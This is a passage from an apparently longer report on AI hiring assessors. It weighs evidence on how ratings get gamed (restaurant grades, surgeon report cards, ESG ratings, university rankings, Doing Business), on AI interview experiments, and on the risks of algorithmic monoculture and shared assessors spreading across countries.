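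In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but agreed that the fall wasn't significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have influenced restaurants beyond the county. That spillover would have to be about as large as the effect in Los Angeles itself, so the outbreak looks like the simpler explanation. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) continued the debate in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*.

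The grades may still have improved health. Ho and colleagues also report that better study designs lack the statistical power to detect even large effects, because a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that customers paid attention to the grades and that scores went up, but not that the food became safer. Lenient inspectors may explain some of the rise in scores. Ho's other research found grade inflation in San Diego, according to the Transparency Policy Project (2015).

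Heart surgery gives the clearest evidence of harm. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass operations in December 1990, and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania began in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can learn things from examining a patient that the states' data don't include. A surgeon could therefore lower a published death rate by operating better or by turning away patients who seemed likely to die.

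*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) compared elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. It covered everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack as well as patients who had bypass surgery, because surgeons can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack. Judged by their hospital use in the previous year, bypass patients in the two states became 2.4% to 5.3% less ill relative to those elsewhere, while heart attack patients did not. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but all of the increase was among healthier patients.

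The reports had some benefits. More of the severely ill heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better equipped to treat them. But on the whole costs rose and health got worse, particularly for patients who had been in hospital the year before. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points. Dranove and colleagues also cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the reports had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

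Earlier studies had found that New York's reports greatly improved care, but most had looked only at patients who had surgery. If surgeons operate on healthier people, fewer of their patients die, even if more people with heart disease die overall. An employer could make the same mistake if it judged an AI assessor only by the people it hired.

Later researchers have questioned how much of this the surgeons caused. Patients also choose hospitals once the figures are public, and Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) points out that these choices are hard to distinguish from surgeons' selection of patients. David Cutler and colleagues compared hospitals within New York instead of comparing states, as NBER's *Medical Report Cards and Hospital Quality* describes. They found that hospitals the state had named as poor performers later had lower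 adjusted death rates. Dranove and colleagues studied only the first few years, and the published version of their paper, Dranove (2003), mentions anecdotal evidence that hospitals took steps to raise quality. Turning patients away has an immediate effect, but training a surgical team takes years, so a short study would tend to detect the harm and miss some of the benefit.

The evidence on environmental ratings is also mixed, even though most of it concerns one agency, KLD, which rated large American companies for socially minded investors. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) expected poor ratings to have the most effect on firms that could improve cheaply or had the most to gain. They studied several hundred firms, making use of KLD's decision to rate more companies. Firms with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other firms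 did. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) found that even firms KLD didn't rate changed their behaviour as it rated more of their peers, but only in heavily regulated industries. Managers at these firms may have expected KLD to rate them next.

Chatterji, Levine and Toffel compared KLD's ratings with records of pollution and regulatory violations to see whether better-rated firms were cleaner. The "concerns" KLD listed summarized a firm's past record fairly well and slightly predicted its future one. The "strengths" didn't predict pollution or violations, so a firm could make itself look better by adding strengths without polluting any less.

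Some firms didn't want a better rating. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos studied such a case in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022). In the early 1990s, KLD rated companies as generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pretax profits to charity, and hoped that the others would give more. The others didn't respond, and the companies rated as generous cut their giving by about a quarter, from above 2% of profits to about 1.5%. Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers didn't want shareholders to think they were wasting money. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model can't produce this result, because it assumes everyone wants a higher score. That assumption is more reasonable for job applicants, few of whom would mind looking too qualified, though some leave degrees off their résumés.

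These studies give the economists' view qualified support. People and firms do respond to what a rating rewards, but whether they improve seems to depend a great deal on how easily they can raise the rating in other ways. A surgeon can decline a risky patient in minutes. A restaurant can't select its customers in the same way, so it has fewer ways to raise its grade without cleaning the kitchen, unless the inspector is lenient. Job applicants are more like the surgeon when they can have an AI model rewrite a résumé in a few minutes.

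### Whether AI judges better than the people it replaces

If AI assessors measured ability more accurately than people do, applicants would gain less from gaming and more from learning. Some supporters of AI assessment think AI is already more accurate. Their strongest evidence is a large field experiment on job interviews.

In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm received 70,884 applications for 48 postings, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned the eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters evaluated the interview and a standardised test result,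 then decided whom to hire.

Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive a job offer, 18% more likely to start work, and 17% more likely to be hired and still be in the job after 30 days. These are relative increases. The main comparison covers 53,660 applicants assigned directly to one kind of interview, according to Zhao and Wei, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Professional recruiters had forecast that the AI interviews would do worse.

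The number of people who started work rose by 18% and the number who stayed for a month rose by 17%, so new employees were about as likely to stay however the firm had interviewed them (1.17 / 1.18 is about 0.99). In a version revised in September 2026, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. The AI interviews seem to have helped the firm find a larger number of acceptable people among the same applicants, but not better ones on average. That is valuable for a call centre that hires in bulk, but the experiment provides little evidence on whether AI interviews would help an employer with one vacancy identify the best applicant.

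Jabarian and Henkel attribute the result to the AI agent's greater consistency. Human recruiters differ in what they ask and how they ask it, so some of the variation between interviews has nothing to do with the applicant. The transcripts show that the AI agent's interviews were more structured, though it still responded to what each applicant said, and that these features were associated with more information relevant to hiring.

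But the AI agent only asked the questions. People judged the answers and made every hiring decision, so the experiment is evidence that AI can be a better interviewer but doesn't show whether it judges answers better. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes algorithms as now widely used to assess recorded interview answers, and the results from the Philippines can't be used to defend that practice.

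The AI interviews also had drawbacks. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that about 7% ran into technical problems and that applicants found the agent much less natural than a person. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews as those led by people, which offsets some of the time saved. Still, nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI, perhaps because they could book a slot sooner. Zhao and Wei warn that results from one provider and one type of job in one country may not apply to others.

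An AI interview can also improve hiring without measuring anything well, by taking up applicants' time. In the *Better Together* (2025) hiring experiments, only about a quarter of the applicants invited to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview completed it, and those who did may have wanted the job more. An employer that compared staff hired before and after it introduced such interviews could easily credit the AI's assessment with an improvement that came from applicants choosing whether to finish. One of the experiments avoids this mistake by giving recruiters the same group of applicants with or without the AI's interview report. Jabarian and Henkel avoid it by using random assignment and counting all applicants in their main results, not just those who finished.

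The applicants in the Philippines had also had little chance to practise. A single AI agent that covers similar topics with everyone is easier to rehearse for than hundreds of recruiters with their own habits, so the consistency that made these interviews informative could become a weakness. Follow-up questions make memorised answers less useful, but applicants who talk to each other will learn those questions too, and only some will prepare by learning the work rather than memorising more answers.

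## The view that the danger is one assessor used by everyone

Sharing an assessor can do harm even if no applicant rehearses for it. Suppose five firms each wrongly reject 40% of the qualified people who apply. If the firms make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject a given qualified applicant is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If the firms share one assessor, they all make the same mistakes and the chance is 40%. Each firm's error rate is the same in both cases, so an auditor who checked the firms one at a time would find no difference.

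Sharing an assessor for only some applicants still causes much of the harm. If the five firms used the shared assessor for a random quarter of applicants and judged the rest independently, about 11% of qualified applicants would be rejected by all five.

Systemic rejection occurs when every organisation turns the same person down. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, retell a case from Cathy O'Neil's work in which employer after employer rejected a man named Kyle Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

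### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm may not give employers better staff, a benefit that might have led some people to accept this harm to individuals. In their model, two firms have one vacancy each, and neither can see the candidates' true worth. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the two evaluators make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest remaining candidate on its ranking.

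Take three candidates worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let that factor be 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm. An evaluator then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average worth of a firm's hire works out as follows:

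| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

A firm gets a better hire on average by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it, and their hires average 61.8, although they would have averaged 62.1 if neither firm had adopted it.

The algorithm raises the average worth of the first hire from 71.4 to 73.6, but lowers that of the second from 52.7 to 50. The firm that hires second always gets the second name on a shared ranking, whereas with separate evaluators it often gets its own first choice, because the two rankings differ at the top. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts, which under the model's conditions should hire its first choice, then meet the next day to rank the remaining candidates again.

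The general result needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on each must be better on average than the second candidate on the same ranking. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking. If both hold, then however good the evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total. Mallows rankings always meet these conditions, but other kinds of noise don't always. In one well-known ranking model, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

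The losses in these examples are small. Sharing the algorithm leaves the two firms about 0.5% worse off in the example above and about 4% worse off in one from Kleinberg and Raghavan. In another of their examples, with three firms and four candidates, the average hire is worth 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. The harm also depends on the algorithm being only slightly better than the evaluators. In the three-candidate example, the harm disappears once the algorithm ranks the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time.

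Later work on worst cases is fairly reassuring for employers. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. According to Hedden and Raghavan, firms that can choose their own assessors get at least half of the best possible total, and usually much more. A guarantee of half is weak by itself, so the reassurance comes mostly from typical cases.

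### When a bad decision becomes a wrong

All these totals measure only the quality of the people hired, not what happens to the people turned away. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman considered the rejected applicants in a 2022 paper. They begin by arguing that an employer who interviews only people in purple shoelaces is foolish but doesn't wrong the other applicants, because employers have no general duty to pursue their own interests efficiently. Discrimination and broken promises are wrong for separate reasons.

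Machine-learning models can pick up equally silly rules. One model seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans, but had learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE", which the ambulance scanner stamped on its images. A hiring model could learn to reject everyone from a particular college because the few graduates in its training data happened to be bad employees.

If one firm uses that model, the college's graduates lose the chance of one job, but if every firm in a sector uses it, they lose access to a whole line of work. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, and that a rule can't be justified if it doesn't even serve the employers' own aims. Even a rule that raises profits may not be justified if the exclusion is severe enough.

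A model can pass the usual tests of fairness between groups and still reject the same individuals everywhere. Creel and Hellman therefore want to reduce these repeated rejections, for instance by adding some randomness to decisions, instead of trying to remove every arbitrary rule.

### Shared ingredients

Competition between vendors might not prevent this if they all build their models from the same ingredients. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed that models which share components, such as training data or an underlying model, will tend to fail the same people. They called the result outcome homogenization and measured it with a ratio:

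homogenization = share of people whom every model fails / product of the models' separate failure rates

Independent failures would produce a ratio of 1. For the five firms that share an assessor, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.01024, or about 39.

Researchers used German credit records and US census data to test whether models trained on the same data make errors on the same people. They trained one set of models on a single shared sample and another set on separate samples of the same size. The error rates were nearly identical, but the models with shared data usually made more of their errors on the same people. The overlap was greater when measured by individual than by racial group, so an audit by race could miss much of it.

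Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects on how much models' failures overlapped. With text, failures overlapped most among the versions that left the shared model unchanged, as expected. With images, failures overlapped more among models trained from scratch than among those built on a shared model. The models in each set also predicted different things, such as whether someone had a job and whether they had health insurance, so these experiments are indirect evidence about employers who judge the same person for similar jobs.

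*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes one way that shared data can cause shared failures. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group of qualified people with an unusual background. The chance that a random training sample of 1,000 past cases contains none of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A sample without them contains no evidence that such people are qualified, however many vendors train models on it, and retraining on the same data won't help. To bring the chance below 1%, the vendors would need a sample of about 4,600 cases.

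Other errors come from random choices during training, so two models can differ even if they learned from the same data. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for some training methods, the chance that every model makes such an error about the same person falls exponentially as the number of models grows. How much vendors gain from building separate models therefore depends on which kind of error is more common, which Cohen and colleagues' theory can't determine for hiring.

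### A fixed number of jobs

The example of the five firms is incomplete because it counts applicants who pass a filter, not those who get a job. Suppose 100 qualified people apply for 60 jobs. With the shared assessor, 60 pass everywhere and take one job each. With independent assessors, about 99 pass at least one filter, but there are still only 60 jobs, so the firms have to be choosier. Either way, 40 people end up without a job.

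Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, worked out what this means for a large market. Each applicant in their model has a true value v, and a firm sees only v plus some random noise X. Firms that share an assessor all see the same noisy estimate, while separate assessors each draw their own noise. A firm makes an offer to everyone whose estimate is above its cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best. With m firms, an applicant gets at least one offer if

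shared assessor: v + X > cutoff

separate assessors: v + max(X₁, …, Xₘ) > cutoff

Separate assessors give each applicant several chances at a lucky score, so firms have to set a higher cutoff to hire the same number of people. This changes which applicants are left out. When there are many firms, nearly everyone's best score includes about the same amount of luck, so getting a job depends on an applicant's true value. With a shared assessor, one unlucky estimate can keep a strong applicant out of every firm, and one lucky estimate can get a weak applicant into any of them. Employers therefore get better staff from separate assessors, even if each is less accurate than the shared one.

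This advantage depends on extreme errors being rare. Hedden and Raghavan cite later work by Peng and Garg showing that if extreme errors are common enough, hiring by many separate assessors is no better than picking applicants at random.

Successful applicants do better under monoculture. They get offers from every firm, so in Peng and Garg's model they all end up at their first choice. They may also be able to bargain for higher pay. Some weaker applicants gain too, because they are more likely to get a job. Those who lose out are mostly good applicants who would almost certainly have found a job with separate assessors.

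A shared assessor also helps people who can't afford to apply widely. Extra applications improve an applicant's chance of a place only when universities judge separately, rather than all seeing the same score. American colleges charged up to $100 per application in 2022–23. Peng and Garg cite figures from the previous year, when applicants who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

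This reply applies to real decisions only to the extent that the number of places is fixed. It nearly is at a university, and at an employer that keeps looking until it fills a vacancy. But a lender that refuses everyone whose chance of default is above 10% doesn't have to lend the money to someone else. Hedden and Raghavan argue that, as a first approximation, lenders also have a fixed sum to lend. The original arithmetic still seems closer to the truth for lenders, and for employers that would rather leave a post empty than lower their threshold.

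Timing also matters, because real applicants may spend months looking, whereas the market in Peng and Garg's model settles all at once. If firms all pursue the same few candidates, some searches will fail, and other applicants will wait longer. The same people could also lose out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent work. Their reply is less convincing when a vendor reuses old results, as pymetrics did for 330 days.

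### What a shared assessor would replace

Raghavan helped to build the 2021 model, but he and Hedden now argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. One reason is that separate recruiters or algorithms don't make independent mistakes either. Human recruiters tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, and separate algorithms often learn from overlapping data. The 1% in the five-firm example is therefore too low a baseline, whether a shared assessor replaces people or other algorithms.

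A single assessor could also combine many opinions. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a market with 1,000 candidates in which each firm had its own noisy estimate of every candidate. Firms made the best hires when they all used the average of those estimates. They did nearly as well when each used its own, and worst when they all relied on one ordinary estimate. But someone must first collect all the separate judgments, which Hedden and Raghavan admit could defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

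The objection they take most seriously is about learning. A firm finds out how good an unproven kind of applicant is only by hiring one. If every firm shares the same low estimate of such people, nobody hires them and the estimate never gets corrected. In a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate assessors led to better hires and better knowledge of who the good candidates were than one ordinary shared assessor did. Pooling all the firms' initial information led to even better hires and about equally good knowledge. But every firm in the simulation could see how well the others' employees performed, which real firms seldom can.

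### Telling agreement on merit from shared error

Perfectly accurate assessors would always agree. Every law firm should turn down someone who hasn't passed the bar exam, and their agreement wouldn't be a failure of monoculture. So when several assessors reject the same people, that doesn't show that they share errors.

Finding more overlap than chance would predict doesn't show it either. Suppose half of all applicants are qualified, and each of five firms independently rejects 40% of the qualified and 90% of the unqualified. Each firm then rejects 65% of applicants, so chance would predict that all five reject 0.65⁵, or 12%, of them. The actual figure is 30%, because all five reject 59% of the unqualified but only 1% of the qualified. The homogenization ratio for rejections is 2.6, even though the firms' errors are independent.

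To separate the two explanations, researchers need several assessors' decisions about the same applicants, and a measure of how well those applicants can do the job that is independent of the assessors. The measure must include people whom every assessor rejected, and ordinary hiring records don't have it for them. The most direct way to get it would be for firms to hire a random sample of rejected applicants and follow their work.

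Researchers could then calculate the homogenization ratio for only the people who turned out to be good at the job. A ratio well above 1 would point to shared error. They should compare people of similar ability, because any assessor is more likely to misjudge a borderline candidate than an outstanding one, and this alone could raise the ratio.

Researchers can test for part of the problem without data on job performance. Bone and colleagues changed only the name and graduation date on an application, so any change in the LLMs' choices couldn't reflect a difference in skills. After post-training, eight of the ten models became less likely to pick older applicants, which looks like a shared bias. The share of applicants whom all ten rejected also rose, from 5.6% to 17.3%. But the experiment can't show whether the models were right about the qualifications they came to agree on, because no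 applicant went on to do the job. The field data that Bommasani and colleagues analysed on repeated rejection at pymetrics have the same limitation.

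## Whether one AI standard will spread across countries

A shared assessor can do more harm if it spreads across countries. Someone rejected by every employer in one country could still look for work in another, unless employers there use the same assessor. The main reason to expect a worldwide AI standard is that credit ratings, university rankings and the World Bank's Doing Business index all became international standards, and the borrowers, universities and governments they rated changed their behaviour in response.

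### Credit ratings

John Moody published the first bond ratings in April 1909, mostly for railway bonds. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and a rating is an opinion on whether the borrower will repay, usually given in letters from AAA downwards. American companies didn't yet have to publish standard accounts, so investors were willing to pay for Moody's manuals, though they were free to ignore the ratings.

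Banks began to lose that freedom in 1931, when a federal regulator let them record bonds rated BBB or better at book value but made them value lower-rated bonds at market prices. In 1936, after thousands of banks had failed, federal regulators barred the rest from buying "speculative" bonds, as defined by "recognized rating manuals". White argues in *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis* that this gave the opinions of a few private firms the force of law. State regulators later tied the capital that insurers had to hold to the same ratings, and pension regulators followed in the 1970s. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), worried that a bogus agency might sell AAA ratings to anyone, created a list of approved agencies and put Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch on it. The SEC added only four more in the next 25 years and never published its criteria, and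 by the end of 2000 mergers had brought the number back to three. Throughout this time, S&P printed a disclaimer under its ratings telling users not to rely on them when making investments.

Basel II, an agreement that bank supervisors from the main financial centres reached in 2004, brought credit ratings into banking rules around the world. *What's Observed in a Rating?* (Esposito and Stark, 2019) notes that the agreement used rating agencies' assessments to work out how much capital a bank must hold. Under Basel II's standard method, a bank that lent €100 million to a company needed €1.6 million of capital if the company was rated AAA, €8 million if it had no rating, and €12 million if it was rated below BB−. Because capital is expensive, a sound company was likely to pay more for its loan if it had no rating, but a weak company was better off unrated.

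By then borrowers were paying for the ratings. The agencies had stopped charging investors in the early 1970s, perhaps because photocopiers had made their rating manuals too easy to share. A borrower could now approach several agencies and use the most favourable rating, a practice known as ratings shopping. It could also design a bond to suit the agencies' formulas.

Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) made this kind of design easy. A CDO buys a pool of loans or bonds and sells claims on the income in layers, called tranches, with the lowest layers taking the first losses. *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) describes a $300 million example from 2003. Its loans had an average rating of BB−, below investment grade, but 79% of the money came from investors who bought AAA notes. Those investors would lose money only if losses exceeded 21% of the pool. The forecast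 was that 14.3% of the pool would default, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. If lenders recover 40% of what they are owed on a bad loan, defaults would have to reach about 35% before the AAA notes lost anything, five standard deviations above the forecast. But the standard deviation is only that small if companies mostly fail for separate reasons, and in a deep recession they fail together.

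After buying or selling loans for this CDO, the manager had to run S&P's own software to confirm that the pool still passed. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that 63% of the deals in their sample used one of four structures, and they suspect that issuers were working from a standard model that aimed for the highest rating at the lowest cost. Those deals held company loans, which did less badly in the crisis than mortgages. *Credit Rating Crisis 2009* similarly argues that, for CDOs in general, the agencies' statistical models failed to allow for defaults rising across the whole economy at once, and that issuers who built deals around those models repeated the mistake many times. Shopping for ratings seems to have mattered less. Tranches rated only by S&P were more likely to be downgraded later, but more than 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies.

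The models used to rate CDOs were flawed, and human judgment made the ratings worse. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and found that one agency's model output was more accurate than the ratings the CDOs actually received.

American house prices stopped rising in 2006, borrowers began to default, and highly rated mortgage securities held by banks in many countries collapsed. White proposed that regulators stop relying on ratings, so that banks could get their information elsewhere and new kinds of assessor could compete. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required American regulators to do much of this, and stories.finance's *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* describes rules that reduced or ended the use of ratings in capital calculations for banks and insurers. Other countries kept ratings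 in their bank rules. The same three agencies still issue more than nine in ten ratings by the SEC's count, so removing a measure from the rules evidently doesn't stop a market from relying on it. Esposito and Stark's explanation is that investors need to know what other investors will pay attention to, and they can learn this from a famous rating even when they doubt the rating itself.

### University rankings

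Governments put university rankings into rules because this saves them from judging universities themselves. Bank regulators used credit ratings for much the same reason. Kaidesoja (2022), in *A theoretical framework for explaining the paradox of university rankings*, describes policymakers as outsourcing part of their decisions to league tables, even as more and more researchers conclude that the tables do more harm than good.

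The UK's High Potential Individual visa, introduced in 2022, lets graduates of leading foreign universities move to the country for work without a job offer. The list of eligible universities is based on world rankings, according to the government's page, *High Potential Individual (HPI) visa*. At first a university had to be in the top 50 of at least two of three global rankings (Times Higher Education, QS and Shanghai). Times Higher Education's *‘High potential individual’ visa to expand to more universities* reports that 42 universities qualified under this rule, and that the first list drew complaints that it included none in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

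An applicant's eligibility depends on whether their university was on the list for the year they graduated. The Standard's *Only HKU included in UK's High Potential Individual visa scheme this year* reports that the Chinese University of Hong Kong was on the list for 2021–22 and later dropped off. Two people could therefore finish the same course a year apart and only one could apply. The cut-off is also a strange way to judge graduates, because global rankings mostly count research papers, citations and prizes won by staff.

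The government has since extended the scheme beyond the top 50. Fragomen's *Important Updates*, from an immigration law firm, adds that further universities can now qualify on national security or foreign policy grounds, so ministers have regained some control over which universities count. Few people have used the visa so far. Chambers' *New expansion of the High Potential Individual HPI visa* reports 2,145 visas in twelve months, against a new cap of 8,000 a year. But other governments have similar rules. The Netherlands offers a job-seeking permit to graduates of universities in the world's top 200, and India's National Overseas Scholarship, for students from disadvantaged groups, favours universities in the QS top 500.

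Some universities have responded to rankings by reporting false figures. Columbia University told *U.S. News* that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. In 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a Columbia mathematics professor, checked this and other claims against public records and found them badly wrong. Columbia later put the share at 57%, and *U.S. News* moved it from second place to 18th. At Temple University, the business school's online MBA held first place for four years on false data, and a court sentenced the former dean to 14 months in prison for fraud. These cases don't show how common misreporting is, because others may have gone undetected.

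Both universities supplied figures to an American ranking. The Shanghai ranking uses public data instead, but it credits highly cited scientists to their main employer. In 2023 the Spanish newspaper El País reported that Saudi universities had paid scientists in Spain to name them as their main employer, which could raise a university's position without anyone moving to Saudi Arabia.

### The Doing Business index

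The World Bank's Doing Business reports compared countries by the time and cost of tasks such as starting a company or getting a building permit. The Bank first put data online in 2002 and published a full ranking in 2006. It intended the ranking to change policy. In 2005 its staff wrote that a single rank created pressure to reform because "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

Other organisations soon used the Doing Business indicators too. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* lists three well-known indexes that included them, from the World Economic Forum, the Heritage Foundation and the Fraser Institute. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, used some of the indicators to decide which countries to fund.

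*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) gives the fullest account of how governments reacted. By 2015 more than 50 had set up reform committees that used the indicators. Between 2007 and 2014 those countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere, and rose 11 places while the others fell 13. They also rose about 1.03 places per reform, compared with 0.55 for countries without a committee, which suggests that the committees chose reforms that counted towards the rank. But Doshi and colleagues couldn't find out when each committee began, so some governments may have set one up after they had started to improve.

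The evidence that publishing the ranks made a difference is weaker. Starting a business was already getting easier in most countries before 2006. Once Doshi and colleagues allowed for this trend, the ranking was associated with about 2% fewer procedures and 5% lower costs, but with no clear change in waiting times or in the capital a new firm needed. Differences as large as the first two would appear by chance about one time in 15. But the Bank had already been releasing the underlying data for several years, so a sudden change in 2006 was unlikely.

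They also ran an experiment with 150 American investment professionals, who read the same four economic facts about an unnamed country based on India. Some were told that it ranked 30th for ease of doing business, some that it ranked 130th, and the rest were given no rank. On a seven-point scale, willingness to recommend investing was 1.1 points higher at rank 30 than at rank 130. The poor rank seems to have put investors off more than the good rank attracted them. Willingness was no higher at rank 30 than with no rank, but it was about one point lower at rank 130 than with no rank. That second gap shrank to 0.6 and became statistically marginal when the analysis controlled for the investors' backgrounds.

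Narendra Modi campaigned on India's poor ranking and, as prime minister, set a target of 50th place, then 30th. A government department produced 46 proposals within about a month of the announcement, and they closely followed the Bank's indicators. The government then began ranking India's own states. In one edition, Modi's party governed seven of the top ten, which could be because those states cooperated better or because the government was rewarding allies.

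None of this shows that doing business became easier. Doshi and colleagues take no position on the quality of the reforms, but they cite research that compared the Bank's measures, which were based on written rules, with surveys of firms. Firms in some low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in countries ranked above them. A government could therefore rise in the ranking by rewriting a regulation that officials seldom followed. In 2018, Sandefur and Wadhwa argued in *Chart of the Week #3* that the Bank should drop the ranking because the numbers weren't credible. In another note that year, they concluded that India rose because the Bank changed its methods, not because of reform.

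The Bank's own staff altered some of the data. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) describe how in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, a report by the law firm WilmerHale. A draft in October 2017 put China 85th, seven places lower than the year before, because its neighbours in the ranking had improved more than it had. The Bank was then asking its member countries, including China, for more capital, and Chinese officials had complained about their position. Senior staff had the team calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, which would have made it 70th. They also considered using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's figures, but that method would have raised other countries too. In the end the team changed three data points, which raised China's score by nearly one point out of 100 and returned it to 78th.

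Staff later changed Saudi Arabia's data so that the country would overtake Jordan on the list of countries that had improved most. The Bank was also selling advice to Saudi Arabia, and after a disappointing result in the 2019 edition, there were efforts to make Doing Business a larger part of that work. Machen and colleagues say their findings don't imply misconduct by any government. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2017, rejected the findings about her role, according to Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship ‘doing business’ report after investigation*.

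The World Bank ended Doing Business in September 2021. Its successor, Business Ready, began in 2024 with 50 economies and separate results for regulation, public services and efficiency. Lawder (2024) describes this design as an attempt to avoid the problems of Doing Business. Governments still want a single overall rank. In January 2026 a Philippine official announced that the country had ranked 53rd out of 101 (The Manila Times, *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report*, 2026). Hong Kong's government objected in *Govt responds to World Bank report* (2025) that some of its results differed from the very good ones other organisations had given it. When there are several ratings, a government can cite whichever suits it, as business schools do.

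### How a private rating becomes a standard

All three ratings began as a cheap way to answer a question that many people had. A bank could research a railway company, and a ministry could study the world's universities, but looking up someone else's number on a single scale costs far less. Regular publication also helps. *The Organizational Engine of Rankings* (Ringel, Brankovic and Werron, 2020) points out that many early rankings were one-off efforts, whereas the influential ones come from organisations with the staff and money to publish regularly.

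People then used the numbers for purposes the rater hadn't planned, and eventually a government wrote them into a rule. That took 22 years for bond ratings but only about two for the Doing Business data. Accuracy had little influence on which numbers governments chose. Regulators used bond ratings because they were available and widely known, and the UK's visa rule selects workers using a measure of research.

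A rule that requires a rating also puts those without one at a disadvantage. In the investor experiment, a country with no rank did as well as one ranked 30th, so people who are free to judge for themselves don't necessarily penalize a missing rank. But a bank that may buy only bonds with a good rating can't buy unrated ones, and a visa officer who must follow a list of universities can't make an exception for one that isn't on it. Automated filters can have the same effect without any law if an employer considers only applicants who have taken its vendor's test.

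These ratings also came under pressure from powerful organisations they assessed. Bond issuers paid the agencies, and China was a shareholder of the World Bank. Job applicants have no comparable influence over an AI vendor, because the employer pays the vendor. This removes one source of corruption, but it also means a vendor loses little when its model wrongly rejects people.

### Why AI assessment might follow the same path

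AI assessment is even cheaper than the earlier ratings. Having an LLM score one more résumé costs very little, and the same model can read applications in dozens of languages. The World Bank, by contrast, needed local experts in every country and took a year to produce each edition.

Multinational employers could spread one standard across countries without government help. A company that hires in Manila, Warsaw and São Paulo has good reasons to buy one system for all three, since it then needs only one contract and head office can compare applicants on the same scale. Vendors gain too, because selling the same product to another subsidiary takes little extra work. The pymetrics data show that this was possible before LLMs, since applicants in India and Australia played the same games for many different employers.

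Even if each country had its own vendors, those vendors could be renting the same few underlying models. Using different developers' models might not add much variety either, since Bone and colleagues' ten models came to agree. A standard could then emerge without anyone publishing it. Applicants in different countries would learn that a certain kind of résumé does well, but might never know that the employers' systems had a common source.

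Outsiders could build rules on the earlier ratings because anyone could look up a country's rank and investors could find out a bond's rating. But an employer normally keeps its AI hiring scores private, and one vendor's 0.7 means nothing to another vendor. The tool can still spread, along with its tendency to favor certain applicants, but governments will find AI assessment harder to write into rules and outsiders will find it harder to notice.

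### What stands in the way

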